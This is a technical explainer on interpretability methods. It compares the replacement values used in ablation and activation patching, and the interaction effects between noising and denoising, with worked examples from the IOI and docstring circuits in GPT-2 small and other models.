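| Mean | whatever varies between prompts | whatever is constant across them |
| Resampled | the details of this prompt | what is constant, plus the details of another prompt |
| Matched counterfactual | only what differs between the two prompts | everything the two prompts share |
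| Optimal | whatever varies between prompts | a fitted constant, which can carry what the prompts share |

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 5 on every prompt. It carries no information about the prompt, but later layers have learned to work with an input of 5, so setting it to zero could greatly impair the model. Setting it to its mean would leave it nearly unchanged.

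The mean depends on which prompts are averaged, and experimenters usually compute it separately at each token position. Li and Janson point out that this can cause a problem with the IOI prompts, which vary in length. If only the longest prompt reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and ablating with it leaves that prompt's activation unchanged. They avoid this by pooling the later positions.

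### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can worsen a model's performance: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing occurs either because the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one or because the new value conflicts with information from other components.

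In one example, a classifier has two possible inputs with different labels and relies entirely on one component to distinguish them. If the experimenter removes the component's information, the classifier can do no better than assign each label a probability of 50%, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier assigns the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite. The component is equally necessary in both cases, but the infinite loss also includes the effect of inserting false information.

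Miller and colleagues tested Pythia-2.8B on the sports-player task, in which the model has to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all of the model's activations with means, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because this gave the model information about a wrong sport as well as removing information about the right one.

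Li and Janson tested how much this choice matters for single components by ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The table gives each method's average loss from ablating one component, and how closely its ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from matched counterfactuals, in which random distinct names replace those in the prompt.

| Replacement value | Average loss | Rank correlation with matched counterfactual |
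|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Mean over task prompts | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Matched counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

Zero ablation changes the ranking most, so it can affect which heads a researcher decides to study as well as how important they look.

Optimal ablation replaces an activation with the constant that minimizes expected loss, so its expected loss cannot be higher than that of zero, mean or resample ablation. All three insert a value that does not depend on the prompt under test. Zero and mean ablation insert a constant, which cannot do better than the best constant. Resample ablation inserts a random value, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. The proof does not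 cover matched counterfactuals, because their activations depend on the original prompt and may contain information about it.

The size of the reduction was not guaranteed. For the median component, the optimal loss was 11.1% of the zero-ablation loss, 17.7% of the resampling loss and 33.0% of the mean-ablation loss. It was 88.9% of the matched-counterfactual loss, although the average optimal and matched-counterfactual losses differ by a factor of more than eight. These two losses must therefore be close for at least half of the components, and most of the gap between the averages comes from the rest.

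### A connection that is necessary only under zero ablation

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to say which replacement value gives the right answer. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so that they would know the model's algorithm exactly.

One of their compiled models, X-Proportion, computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "y, x, z, x, w", the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. The model has two layers with one attention head each, but it does not use the first layer's head or the second layer's MLP. The parts left to consider are the input, the first layer's MLP, the second layer's head and the output.

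One connection runs directly from the input to the head. It carries a vector that encodes both the token and its position, but the head uses only the position from this connection. Each position has the same code whatever letter occupies it, so resampling the connection from another input leaves the position codes and the output unchanged. Setting the connection to zero removes the position codes, which the head relies on. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

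This affected Conmy and colleagues' earlier evaluation of circuit-discovery algorithms. They tested ACDC, which removes connections one at a time; Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts it can mask; and Head Importance Scoring, which uses gradients to estimate each part's importance. All three used or approximated resampling, but the reference circuit included the connection that is necessary only under zero ablation. The algorithms therefore appeared to miss part of the correct circuit, although that part had no effect under resampling.

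Miller and colleagues first adapted Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Scoring to score connections, as ACDC already did, rather than whole components. They then compared the three algorithms' output with both versions of the reference circuit. When the reference was the resampling version, each algorithm selected every correct connection and no incorrect ones at some threshold. The same was true for a second compiled model, which reverses a sequence.

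Other replacement values can give either result. A mean computed separately at each position would preserve the position codes, so the connection would be dispensable, whereas a single mean over all positions would erase them. Optimal ablation could also do either, depending on the version. When Li and Janson ablate single components, they fit a separate constant for each position, which could reproduce the position codes. When they evaluate circuits, they fit one constant for all positions, which could not.

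### Scoring the IOI circuit again

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to get a score of 87% for the IOI circuit. They computed each mean from about seven three-name prompts per template, and treated a head as part of the circuit only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
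|---|---|
| Ablate connections (edges) instead of whole heads (nodes) | substantially higher |
| Use resampled values instead of means | lower |
| Ablate outside heads or edges at all positions, but leave circuit parts intact everywhere | consistently lower |
| Compute the mean from more three-name prompts | rises steadily |
| Use BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | higher |

The paper describes the change of positions as ablating "at every token position" rather than only at those the circuit specifies. In an ABBA prompt, the correct name comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", while in a BABA prompt the repeated name comes first.

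Miller and colleagues used a t-test to compare means and resampled values as replacements. The difference was significant when they ablated nodes (p = 0.00001) but not edges. They describe the other differences as systematic or substantial but report no tests for them.

Names carried over from other prompts could explain why the score is lowest with resampling and rises as the dataset grows, though Miller and colleagues did not test this. A resampled activation is in effect a mean over one prompt, so it carries that prompt's names into the run. A mean over seven prompts still carries traces of seven sets of names, and a larger dataset dilutes them further.

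When Miller and colleagues ablated edges and respected the circuit's token positions, the median score was well above 100%. This test matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis best, because they specified their circuit in terms of edges and positions. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The ablated connections must therefore, on balance, have been lowering the logit difference, and the circuit omits that part of the model's behaviour. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues would have trusted their circuit less after such a result, and might have included different edges.

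The docstring circuit's score also depends on the replacement value. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit scored significantly better with mean values than with resampled ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether circuits in newer models withstand a change of replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections, and finds circuits by patching from counterfactual prompts. Under mean ablation, its docstring circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one for Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.92. The circuits that withstood such a change generally kept most of the model's connections.

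Some findings stay the same when the replacement value changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a task in which every sum in the prompt has an answer that is one too high, and the model has to continue the pattern. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra one reduced accuracy on the shifted answers to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. The result was the same whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros, with their means or with their outputs on a matching ordinary sum.

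*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks on Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Under zero ablation, removing a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLPs hurt the task about as much as removing another task's circuit. The conclusions held when the experiments were repeated with mean ablation.

These studies differ in how much of the model they ablated. The two stable results came from ablating a limited set of components. The docstring circuits ran with most other connections ablated, so any distortion from the replacement values could accumulate. *Circuit Condensation* also reports that its results are consistent with sensitivity to the replacement values growing as more edges are ablated.

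### When real activations make an unreal combination

*MIB* cites several studies that favour copying activations from a real prompt over setting them to zero, because each component then takes only values that it would have on some input. But values that are normal individually can still form a combination that the model never produces.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a geometric example to prove that copying part of one normal activation into another can produce an abnormal one. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and normal activations fill a disc of radius r. One activation lies at the right edge of the disc and another at the top. Copying the horizontal coordinate of the first into the second produces a point r to the right of the centre and r above it, which is about 1.41r from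 the centre and therefore outside the disc. The only convex shapes that avoid this problem are boxes aligned with the axes, because they are the only ones in which each coordinate can vary independently of the others.

The same reasoning applies to whole components if we treat all the activations in a layer as one vector. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. Nearly any replacement, even an optimal constant, therefore takes the model off-distribution in this strict sense, but this matters only if later layers respond to the difference.

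A patched activation can diverge from the original without changing a later layer's output. If the layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless for claims about what the layer computes as a whole.

In other cases, the patch produces the expected output through a route the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which an activation of four numbers feeds three units. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network chooses class A if the three outputs sum to more than zero. Class A has two normal activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The experimenter tries to change the output from B to A by adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5,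 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the two A activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shift works on both B activations, but on the first it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every normal activation. An experimenter who looked only at the output would miss this and conclude that the network had recognised class A in its usual way.

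The last row, which follows from the same weights, shows a risk of mean ablation. The network assigns each of two activations to class A, but not their average. Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant if later computation is linear and the loss is squared error, but that it can be arbitrarily poor in a nonlinear model.

Grant and colleagues also extend the network to show that a patch can look harmless in one context and change the output in another. When an added input is below 0.75, the patched network still predicts A. If the input is between 0.75 and 1, the network predicts a third class, C, which normally requires an input above 1. Testing a patch on a narrow set of prompts could miss such a change.

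They then checked whether interventions on real language models produce unusual activations. They tested three methods:

- adding a difference of means, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct;
- replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features, in the same model;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions in an activation encode a variable and swaps only those, in a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

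For each of the three methods, Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with normal ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance one set of points has to move to match the other. This distance was always larger than the distance between two sets of normal activations. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. They did not measure plain zero, mean or resample ablation, so the result does not show how far those move a model from its normal activations.

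For methods such as DAS that learn what to swap, their remedy is to add a training penalty for the distance between the patched activation and a target. The target is the average of normal activations that already have the intended combination of values. If a patch should produce "red" and "square", for example, the target comes from inputs that are red and square. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing the accuracy of the interventions.

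In a small network trained on artificial data, a variant of the penalty, used alone, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence was associated with lower accuracy on classes outside the training set and accounted for 73% of the variance in that accuracy.

The penalty is only a partial remedy. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden routes, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. The penalty also can't be applied directly to plain ablation, which has no learned part to train. Their other recommendations apply more widely. They suggest reporting how far an intervention moves activations from normal and testing the intervention in varied contexts.

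### Whether one replacement value is canonical

Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as, "in a certain sense", the canonical way to measure a component's importance. They ask how well the model could have performed the task without the component. The replacement value must therefore contain no information about the particular prompt, and it should do as little other damage as possible. If two replacements both lack this information but one gives a higher loss, the extra loss cannot come from missing information about the prompt. Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing.

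They support this with results on whole circuits. Their representation of GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. On the IOI task, the best circuit with 1,000 connections under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under matched counterfactuals, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

The ablation method also affects how the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand compares with other circuits. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than theirs. Under the other methods, an automated search found circuits with fewer connections and losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, since the handmade circuit came from careful study and probably contains the important parts. But they are assuming that the circuit is good, which is part of what an ablation test is supposed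 to establish.

They also applied optimal ablation to factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's token vectors with a fitted constant instead of adding noise. Restoring the outputs of attention layers 30–34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas with noise no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15–23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise, so optimal ablation gave a sharper contrast between layers. They fitted the constant to make restoring the component work as well as possible, which may contribute to the high peak but does not explain the lower values elsewhere.

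A replacement value that gives a lower loss does not necessarily measure importance more accurately. Li and Janson acknowledge that fitted constants might activate mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task, which would make a circuit look more capable than it is. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by maintaining many spare mechanisms, but the backup heads in the IOI circuit show that at least some exist. They also concede that there may be no rigorous way to prove one measure of importance correct.

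Miller and colleagues argue that no single replacement value is correct, because "the ablation partly determines the task". To complete an IOI prompt, the model must work out that a name should come next and then choose the right one. Every prompt in the dataset calls for a name, so replacing an activation with its mean over the dataset can preserve that information, and the test then covers only the choice between names. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for a researcher who also wants the circuit to include the mechanism that works out that a name should come next.

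The two positions lead to different interpretations of the same numbers. For the median component on IOI, the loss under zero ablation is nine times the optimal loss. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing, because the optimal constant contains no more information about the individual prompt than zero does. But the constant can contain information that all the prompts share, such as that a name comes next. If supplying that information is part of the task, some of the excess is a real effect of removing the component. X-Proportion is a clear example, since its position codes never vary but the model still depends on them.

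Miller and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about what a test should remove. No property of the model determines whether shared information belongs to the task, so researchers have to decide. Optimal ablation requires the same decision, because its constant depends on the prompts used to fit it and on whether each position gets its own constant.

Li and Janson's distinction still matters once that decision is made. Zero ablation removes the information that a name comes next, but it may also disrupt later layers for unrelated reasons, and the score combines the two effects. Fitting the constant on a mixture of prompts, only some of which call for a name, might give a cleaner test. The constant could no longer encode that a name comes next, and the fitting would still limit the unrelated damage. Li and Janson's version with one constant for all positions would suit this test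 because it does not require the prompts to match word for word.

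## Which run is patched, and how components interact

Most of the ablations described so far are a form of noising, since they overwrite part of a clean run. Denoising instead restores a clean activation in the counterfactual run. The two procedures can give very different results for the same component and pair of prompts. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, head 9.6 ranks second out of 144 heads by denoising and 142nd by noising.

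### Two toy models

In a toy model, two heads, A and B, each output 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input. In one version, the model answers correctly, for a score of 1, if at least one head outputs 1. Denoising A sets its output to 1 in a run where both heads would otherwise output 0, so the score rises from 0 to 1 and A's measured effect is 1. Noising A sets its output to 0 in a run where B still outputs 1, so the score stays at 1 and A's measured effect is 0.

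In another version, the model needs both heads. Denoising A leaves the score at 0 because B still outputs 0, while noising A lowers the score from 1 to 0. The two procedures agree only if the heads' contributions are additive, for example if each head adds half a point to the score.

| How the model uses the heads | Denoising A | Noising A | Noising minus denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 1 | 0 | −1 |
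| The model needs both heads | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each head adds half a point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first two arrangements as OR and AND gates. They interpret denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. Each head is sufficient but not necessary in an OR gate, and necessary but not sufficient in an AND gate.

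"Sufficient" here means sufficient given everything the two prompts share. If restoring one head changes the output from "Rome" to "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt, other parts of the model still had to determine that a city comes next.

A denoised activation also carries the results of earlier computation on the clean input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to both words. If the counterfactual prompt replaces both words with random ones, noising finds the head, the neuron and both words' token vectors, since the model needs all of them. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects both words. Restoring the head doesn't help, because it brings "Nobel" to a position that no longer holds "Peace".

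Denoising can therefore restore a behaviour without patching most of the circuit. In the Nobel example, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough. An experimenter who noises everything else must also leave the connection from the head to the neuron intact. Heimersheim and Nanda say that a successful denoising experiment identifies a cross-section of the circuit. They expect real transformers to contain both kinds of gate. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like part of an AND gate, and redundant heads behave like an OR gate, so neither noising nor denoising reliably finds the whole circuit.

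### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the gap between the two procedures as a quantity in its own right. Let a be the clean input, a′ the counterfactual input, M the component and Y the output metric. There are four runs:

Clean run: Y(a)

Counterfactual run: Y(a′)

Denoised run: Y(a′, M(a))

Noised run: Y(a, M(a′))

The effect by denoising is the pure indirect effect (PIE), and the effect by noising is what they call the natural indirect effect (NIE):

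PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Both formulas measure what happens when M's activation changes from its counterfactual value to its clean value. In the PIE, the rest of the model is processing the counterfactual input, and in the NIE it is processing the clean one. Subtracting gives the interaction term:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

INT is the last column of the toy table. A positive value means the component has a larger effect when the rest of the model runs on the clean input, and a negative value means it has a smaller effect. Measuring INT takes two patched runs per component instead of one, or 288 runs per pair of prompts for the heads of GPT-2 small.

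The same term completes the sum that Pearl found did not always add up. The pure direct effect (PDE) is the effect of changing the input while M keeps its counterfactual activation, or Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′). Adding the formulas shows that

total effect = PIE + PDE + INT

In Pearl's example, a drug and an aspirin work only together, as in an AND gate, so the pure indirect effect (PIE) and pure direct effect (PDE) are zero and the whole effect is interaction (INT).

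Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising result "natural", following the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, whose natural indirect effect changes the mediator while the treatment is in force. Pearl and Vig and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" to mean the pure indirect effect (PIE).

An indirect effect may therefore contain a hidden interaction in noising studies. Vig and colleagues' gender-bias study and Meng and colleagues' study of factual recall used denoising, so their estimates exclude INT. Excluding INT makes a component that acts mainly through it seem unimportant.

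### Where the interaction comes from

An attention head adds its output to a residual stream that already holds everything from earlier layers, and the other heads in the same layer add their outputs too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these other routes to the later layers the bypass. Patching the head changes its own contribution but not the bypass, so the later layers receive a mix of clean and counterfactual contributions. Every component has a bypass because the residual stream runs past all of them.

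Let Ψ be the function that the later layers compute, from the residual stream at this point to the output metric. Let z′ be the stream in the counterfactual run, δM the change in the component's output between the two inputs and δB the change in the bypass. The four runs evaluate Ψ at four points:

Counterfactual run: Ψ(z′)

Denoised run: Ψ(z′ + δM)

Noised run: Ψ(z′ + δB)

Clean run: Ψ(z′ + δM + δB)

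If Ψ were linear, adding δM would change the score by the same amount from either starting point, and INT would be zero. If Ψ instead squares its input, and the stream is a single number with z′ = 0, δM = 1 and δB = 2, then the four possible stream values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their scores are 0, 1, 4 and 9. The PIE is 1 − 0 = 1, the NIE is 9 − 4 = 5, and INT is 5 − 1 = 4. The component adds 1 to the stream in both cases, but this raises the score more when the stream starts at 2 than when it starts at 0, because Ψ is steeper there.

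To get a general formula, Vaidyanathan and colleagues fade in the two changes gradually. They let g(s, t) be the score when the stream contains a fraction s of δM and a fraction t of δB. Then

INT = [g(1, 1) − g(0, 1)] − [g(1, 0) − g(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the NIE and the second is the PIE. Their difference measures how the slope in s changes as t goes from 0 to 1, which makes it an average second derivative. It follows that

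|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × K

where the first two factors are the lengths of the two changes and K is the greatest curvature of Ψ in the region between the four points. In the squaring example, the curvature is 2 everywhere, and the bound is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, exactly the value of INT. In general INT can be much smaller, because the two changes may point in directions that the later layers process independently.

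The bound is a reason to expect less interaction when the two prompts are similar. As a partial check, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six IOI heads step by step from their clean values towards their counterfactual values. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to how far the activations were moved. INT was negative for Name Mover Head 9.9 and positive for S-Inhibition Head 8.6.

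They also found very little interaction in models compiled with Tracr, the tool Miller and colleagues used to build transformers with known algorithms. They conclude that benchmarks based on such models probably don't reproduce the interactions in trained ones. They attribute the low interaction to compiled models being piecewise affine, or made of linear pieces joined at corners. This can't be the whole explanation, because the inputs of a piecewise affine function can interact strongly. For example, the AND gate above is max(0, A + B − 1), which has two linear pieces and an INT of 1. INT is guaranteed to be zero only if all four runs fall on the same piece.

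### How far the two rankings agree

Researchers often use patching to decide which heads to study next, so the order of the effects can matter more than their size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the NIE and PIE rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, choosing models to match the original circuit studies of each task. In subject-verb agreement, the model must choose a verb form that matches the subject.

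| Task | Change to the prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | subject changed between singular and plural | 0.989 |
| IOI | names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | profession replaced | 0.826 |
| Greater-than | last two digits of the starting year changed to 01 | 0.517 |
| IOI | all names replaced by unrelated ones | 0.509 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that agreement is high where the clean and counterfactual prompts are nearly alike and low where they differ more. The two IOI rows are the best evidence for this because they share the same model and task.

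The rankings agree much less in the greater-than row than in the row where the edit makes a subject plural, although changing two digits of a year hardly seems a larger edit. This doesn't contradict the bound, which depends on distances between activations rather than between texts. Changing 1745 to 1701 leaves the sentence almost intact but makes nearly every two-digit ending a correct answer.

The fairly high agreement for gender bias is consistent with earlier work by Vig and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that the direct and indirect effects of gender edits nearly add up to the total effect. They called this surprising in such a nonlinear model. To find out why, they computed each attention head's indirect effect by both noising and denoising on every sentence of the nurse-and-farmer type. A straight line fitted to these pairs of values had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00,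 so the two procedures gave nearly the same effect on average. The line accounted for 78% of the variance.

The two results can't be compared numerically because they come from different experiments. Vig and colleagues overwrote attention weights, pooled all heads and sentences, and tested whether the values matched. A few heads with large effects can dominate such a fit, while a rank correlation gives every head equal weight, including the many whose effects are near zero and whose order changes easily.

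The choice of sentences also matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the earlier result to the similarity of the prompts in the profession sentences, but Vig and colleagues ran this test on the nurse-and-farmer sentences, where the edit only changes "she" to "he". Similarity between prompts may still explain the result, because a nonlinear function is close to linear over small changes, and the average total effect in GPT-2 small was 0.25 on the nurse-and-farmer sentences, compared with 112 on the profession sentences.

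### What each ranking misses

The interaction can be large, as it is for head 9.9. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired 1,000 IOI prompts with counterfactual prompts that use the same template and three new names. The counterfactual prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so little in it favors one name over the other. Patching 9.9's clean output into the counterfactual run writes "Mary" into the residual stream and raises the logit difference by 2.575. Patching its counterfactual output into the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. INT is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, so the head's effect is nearly nine-tenths smaller when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt.

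The next table shows this head and others from the circuit. Ranks run from the most helpful head (1) to the most harmful (144).

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
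| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising underestimates the importance of the heads that write the answer. By this measure, head 9.6 even looks harmful, although it copies the correct name into the output. Four of the eight Backup Name Movers behave much like Name Movers, and these rank between 4th and 12th by PIE. By NIE, head 9.0 falls to 128th, while the other three fall to 15th or lower but stay in the top 26, which is the number of heads in the circuit.

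Denoising undervalues the heads that detect the repeated name. All nine of the circuit's Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 does by PIE. As with the Alice-and-Bob prompts, the counterfactual run contains no "Mary" for the Name Movers to copy, so a signal to avoid "John" doesn't help. The S-Inhibition Heads, which pass the signal on, have small PIEs for the same reason.

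Subtracting INT from a noising result gives the PIE, which misses some effects itself, so it doesn't reveal a component's true contribution. A Duplicate Token Head, for example, contributes by passing information to other heads, so separating its effect from theirs would remove the reason it matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting INT instead of trying to eliminate it.

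Choosing more similar prompts doesn't solve the problem either. With swapped names, INT is nearly zero and the two rankings are almost the same, but heads that matter are then missing from the top of both. All four Induction Heads drop out of the top 26 by NIE, including 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. If the swap exchanges the two names throughout the prompt, the repeated name stays in the same position, so patching a head that carries only this position has no effect. That would explain why Zhang and Nanda detected 5.5 with an edit that changed which of the two earlier names was repeated.

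The values in the table are averages, and the PIE varies a good deal across prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Patching several components at once

Single effects also fail to predict what happens when an experimenter patches several components together. For two components A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the joint effect of noising as

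NIE(A and B) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is the cross-interaction. It is the amount by which A's effect changes once B is already ablated, and the other way round. In the OR gate, noising either head alone has no effect and noising both has an effect of 1, so xINT is +1. In the AND gate, each head alone has an effect of 1 and so do both together, which makes xINT −1. These signs are the reverse of those for INT, because xINT compares a component's effect with its effect in a damaged model, while INT compares it with the effect in a counterfactual run and subtracts in the other direction.

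Larger sets have an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of these terms, too many to measure one by one, but researchers can treat whole groups as single components.

Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 of the model's heads lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating only the circuit has the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs, so a few extreme prompts can't be responsible for the result. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Shi and colleagues made a related observation in 2024 by removing connections rather than heads.

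The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help. When the circuit is already ablated, ablating them raises it by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is the difference between these two effects, −2.52. A claim that the other heads help or hurt is therefore incomplete without the state of the circuit.

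Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scores differently on ABBA and BABA prompts, and cross-interaction may also explain this difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the score into its parts and found that the total cross-interaction differed by 3.10 between the two kinds of prompt. The heads' individual interactions differed by 1.12 in the opposite direction, which offset only part of the difference in cross-interaction.

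Vig and colleagues had already compared joint effects with sums of single effects. For attention heads on the nurse-and-farmer sentences, the sum differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the GPT-2 model. The gap was much larger for neurons on the profession sentences. In GPT-2 small, the single effects summed to 4.0, while overwriting all the neurons at once gave an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2.

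They concluded that neurons work synergistically. Some of the synergy may come from their metric, though, because it measures proportional changes in a ratio of probabilities. Suppose 100 neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.05, regardless of what the others do. Each has an effect of 0.05, and these add up to 5. But together the neurons multiply the ratio by about 131, an effect of about 130. On a logarithmic scale, the same neurons would show no interaction.

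### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers observed interactions of this kind well before anyone decomposed them. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search with the Name Movers disabled and found that heads that had previously had little direct effect on the output now had a noticeable one. The eight strongest, the Backup Name Movers, had behaved in different ways before the knockout. Four resembled Name Movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name.

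Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. A model trained this way benefits from having parts that can take over for others. They did not test this idea or whether compensation occurs in other settings.

McGrath and colleagues named this phenomenon the "Hydra effect" in 2023. Heimersheim and Nanda report that McGrath and colleagues found other components made up for about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed. At that rate, ablating a component that adds 2 to the logit of the right answer would lower the logit by only 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda find this fairly reassuring, because the remaining 30% of an important component's effect is usually still visible. The IOI results are less reassuring, because the Name Movers as a group lost almost all of their apparent effect,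 and noising 9.6 alone gives the wrong sign.

Redundancy also makes it hard to know whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but an explanation that mentions only one is missing half the mechanism. They therefore proposed a further test. An experimenter removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the full model, and compares the logit differences that remain:

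incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. If the circuit lacks a backup that the model has, removing the right K will break the circuit but not the model. The IOI circuit had low incompleteness when K was a random set of heads or an entire group, such as the Name Movers. But when Wang and colleagues built K one head at a time to maximize the score, they found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers usually could not interpret them.

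They also tested a simpler circuit with no Backup or Negative Name Movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. A test that only checks whether a circuit reproduces the model's output would have ranked it above the 26-head circuit.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the NIE of each of the eight backup heads changed when they ablated the Name Movers. A true backup should become more important. The NIE of head 10.2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and those of 10.6 and 11.9 rise by less. Head 11.2 goes from harmful to helpful, from −0.36 to 0.24. But 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four heads that most resemble Name Movers, change by at most 0.02.

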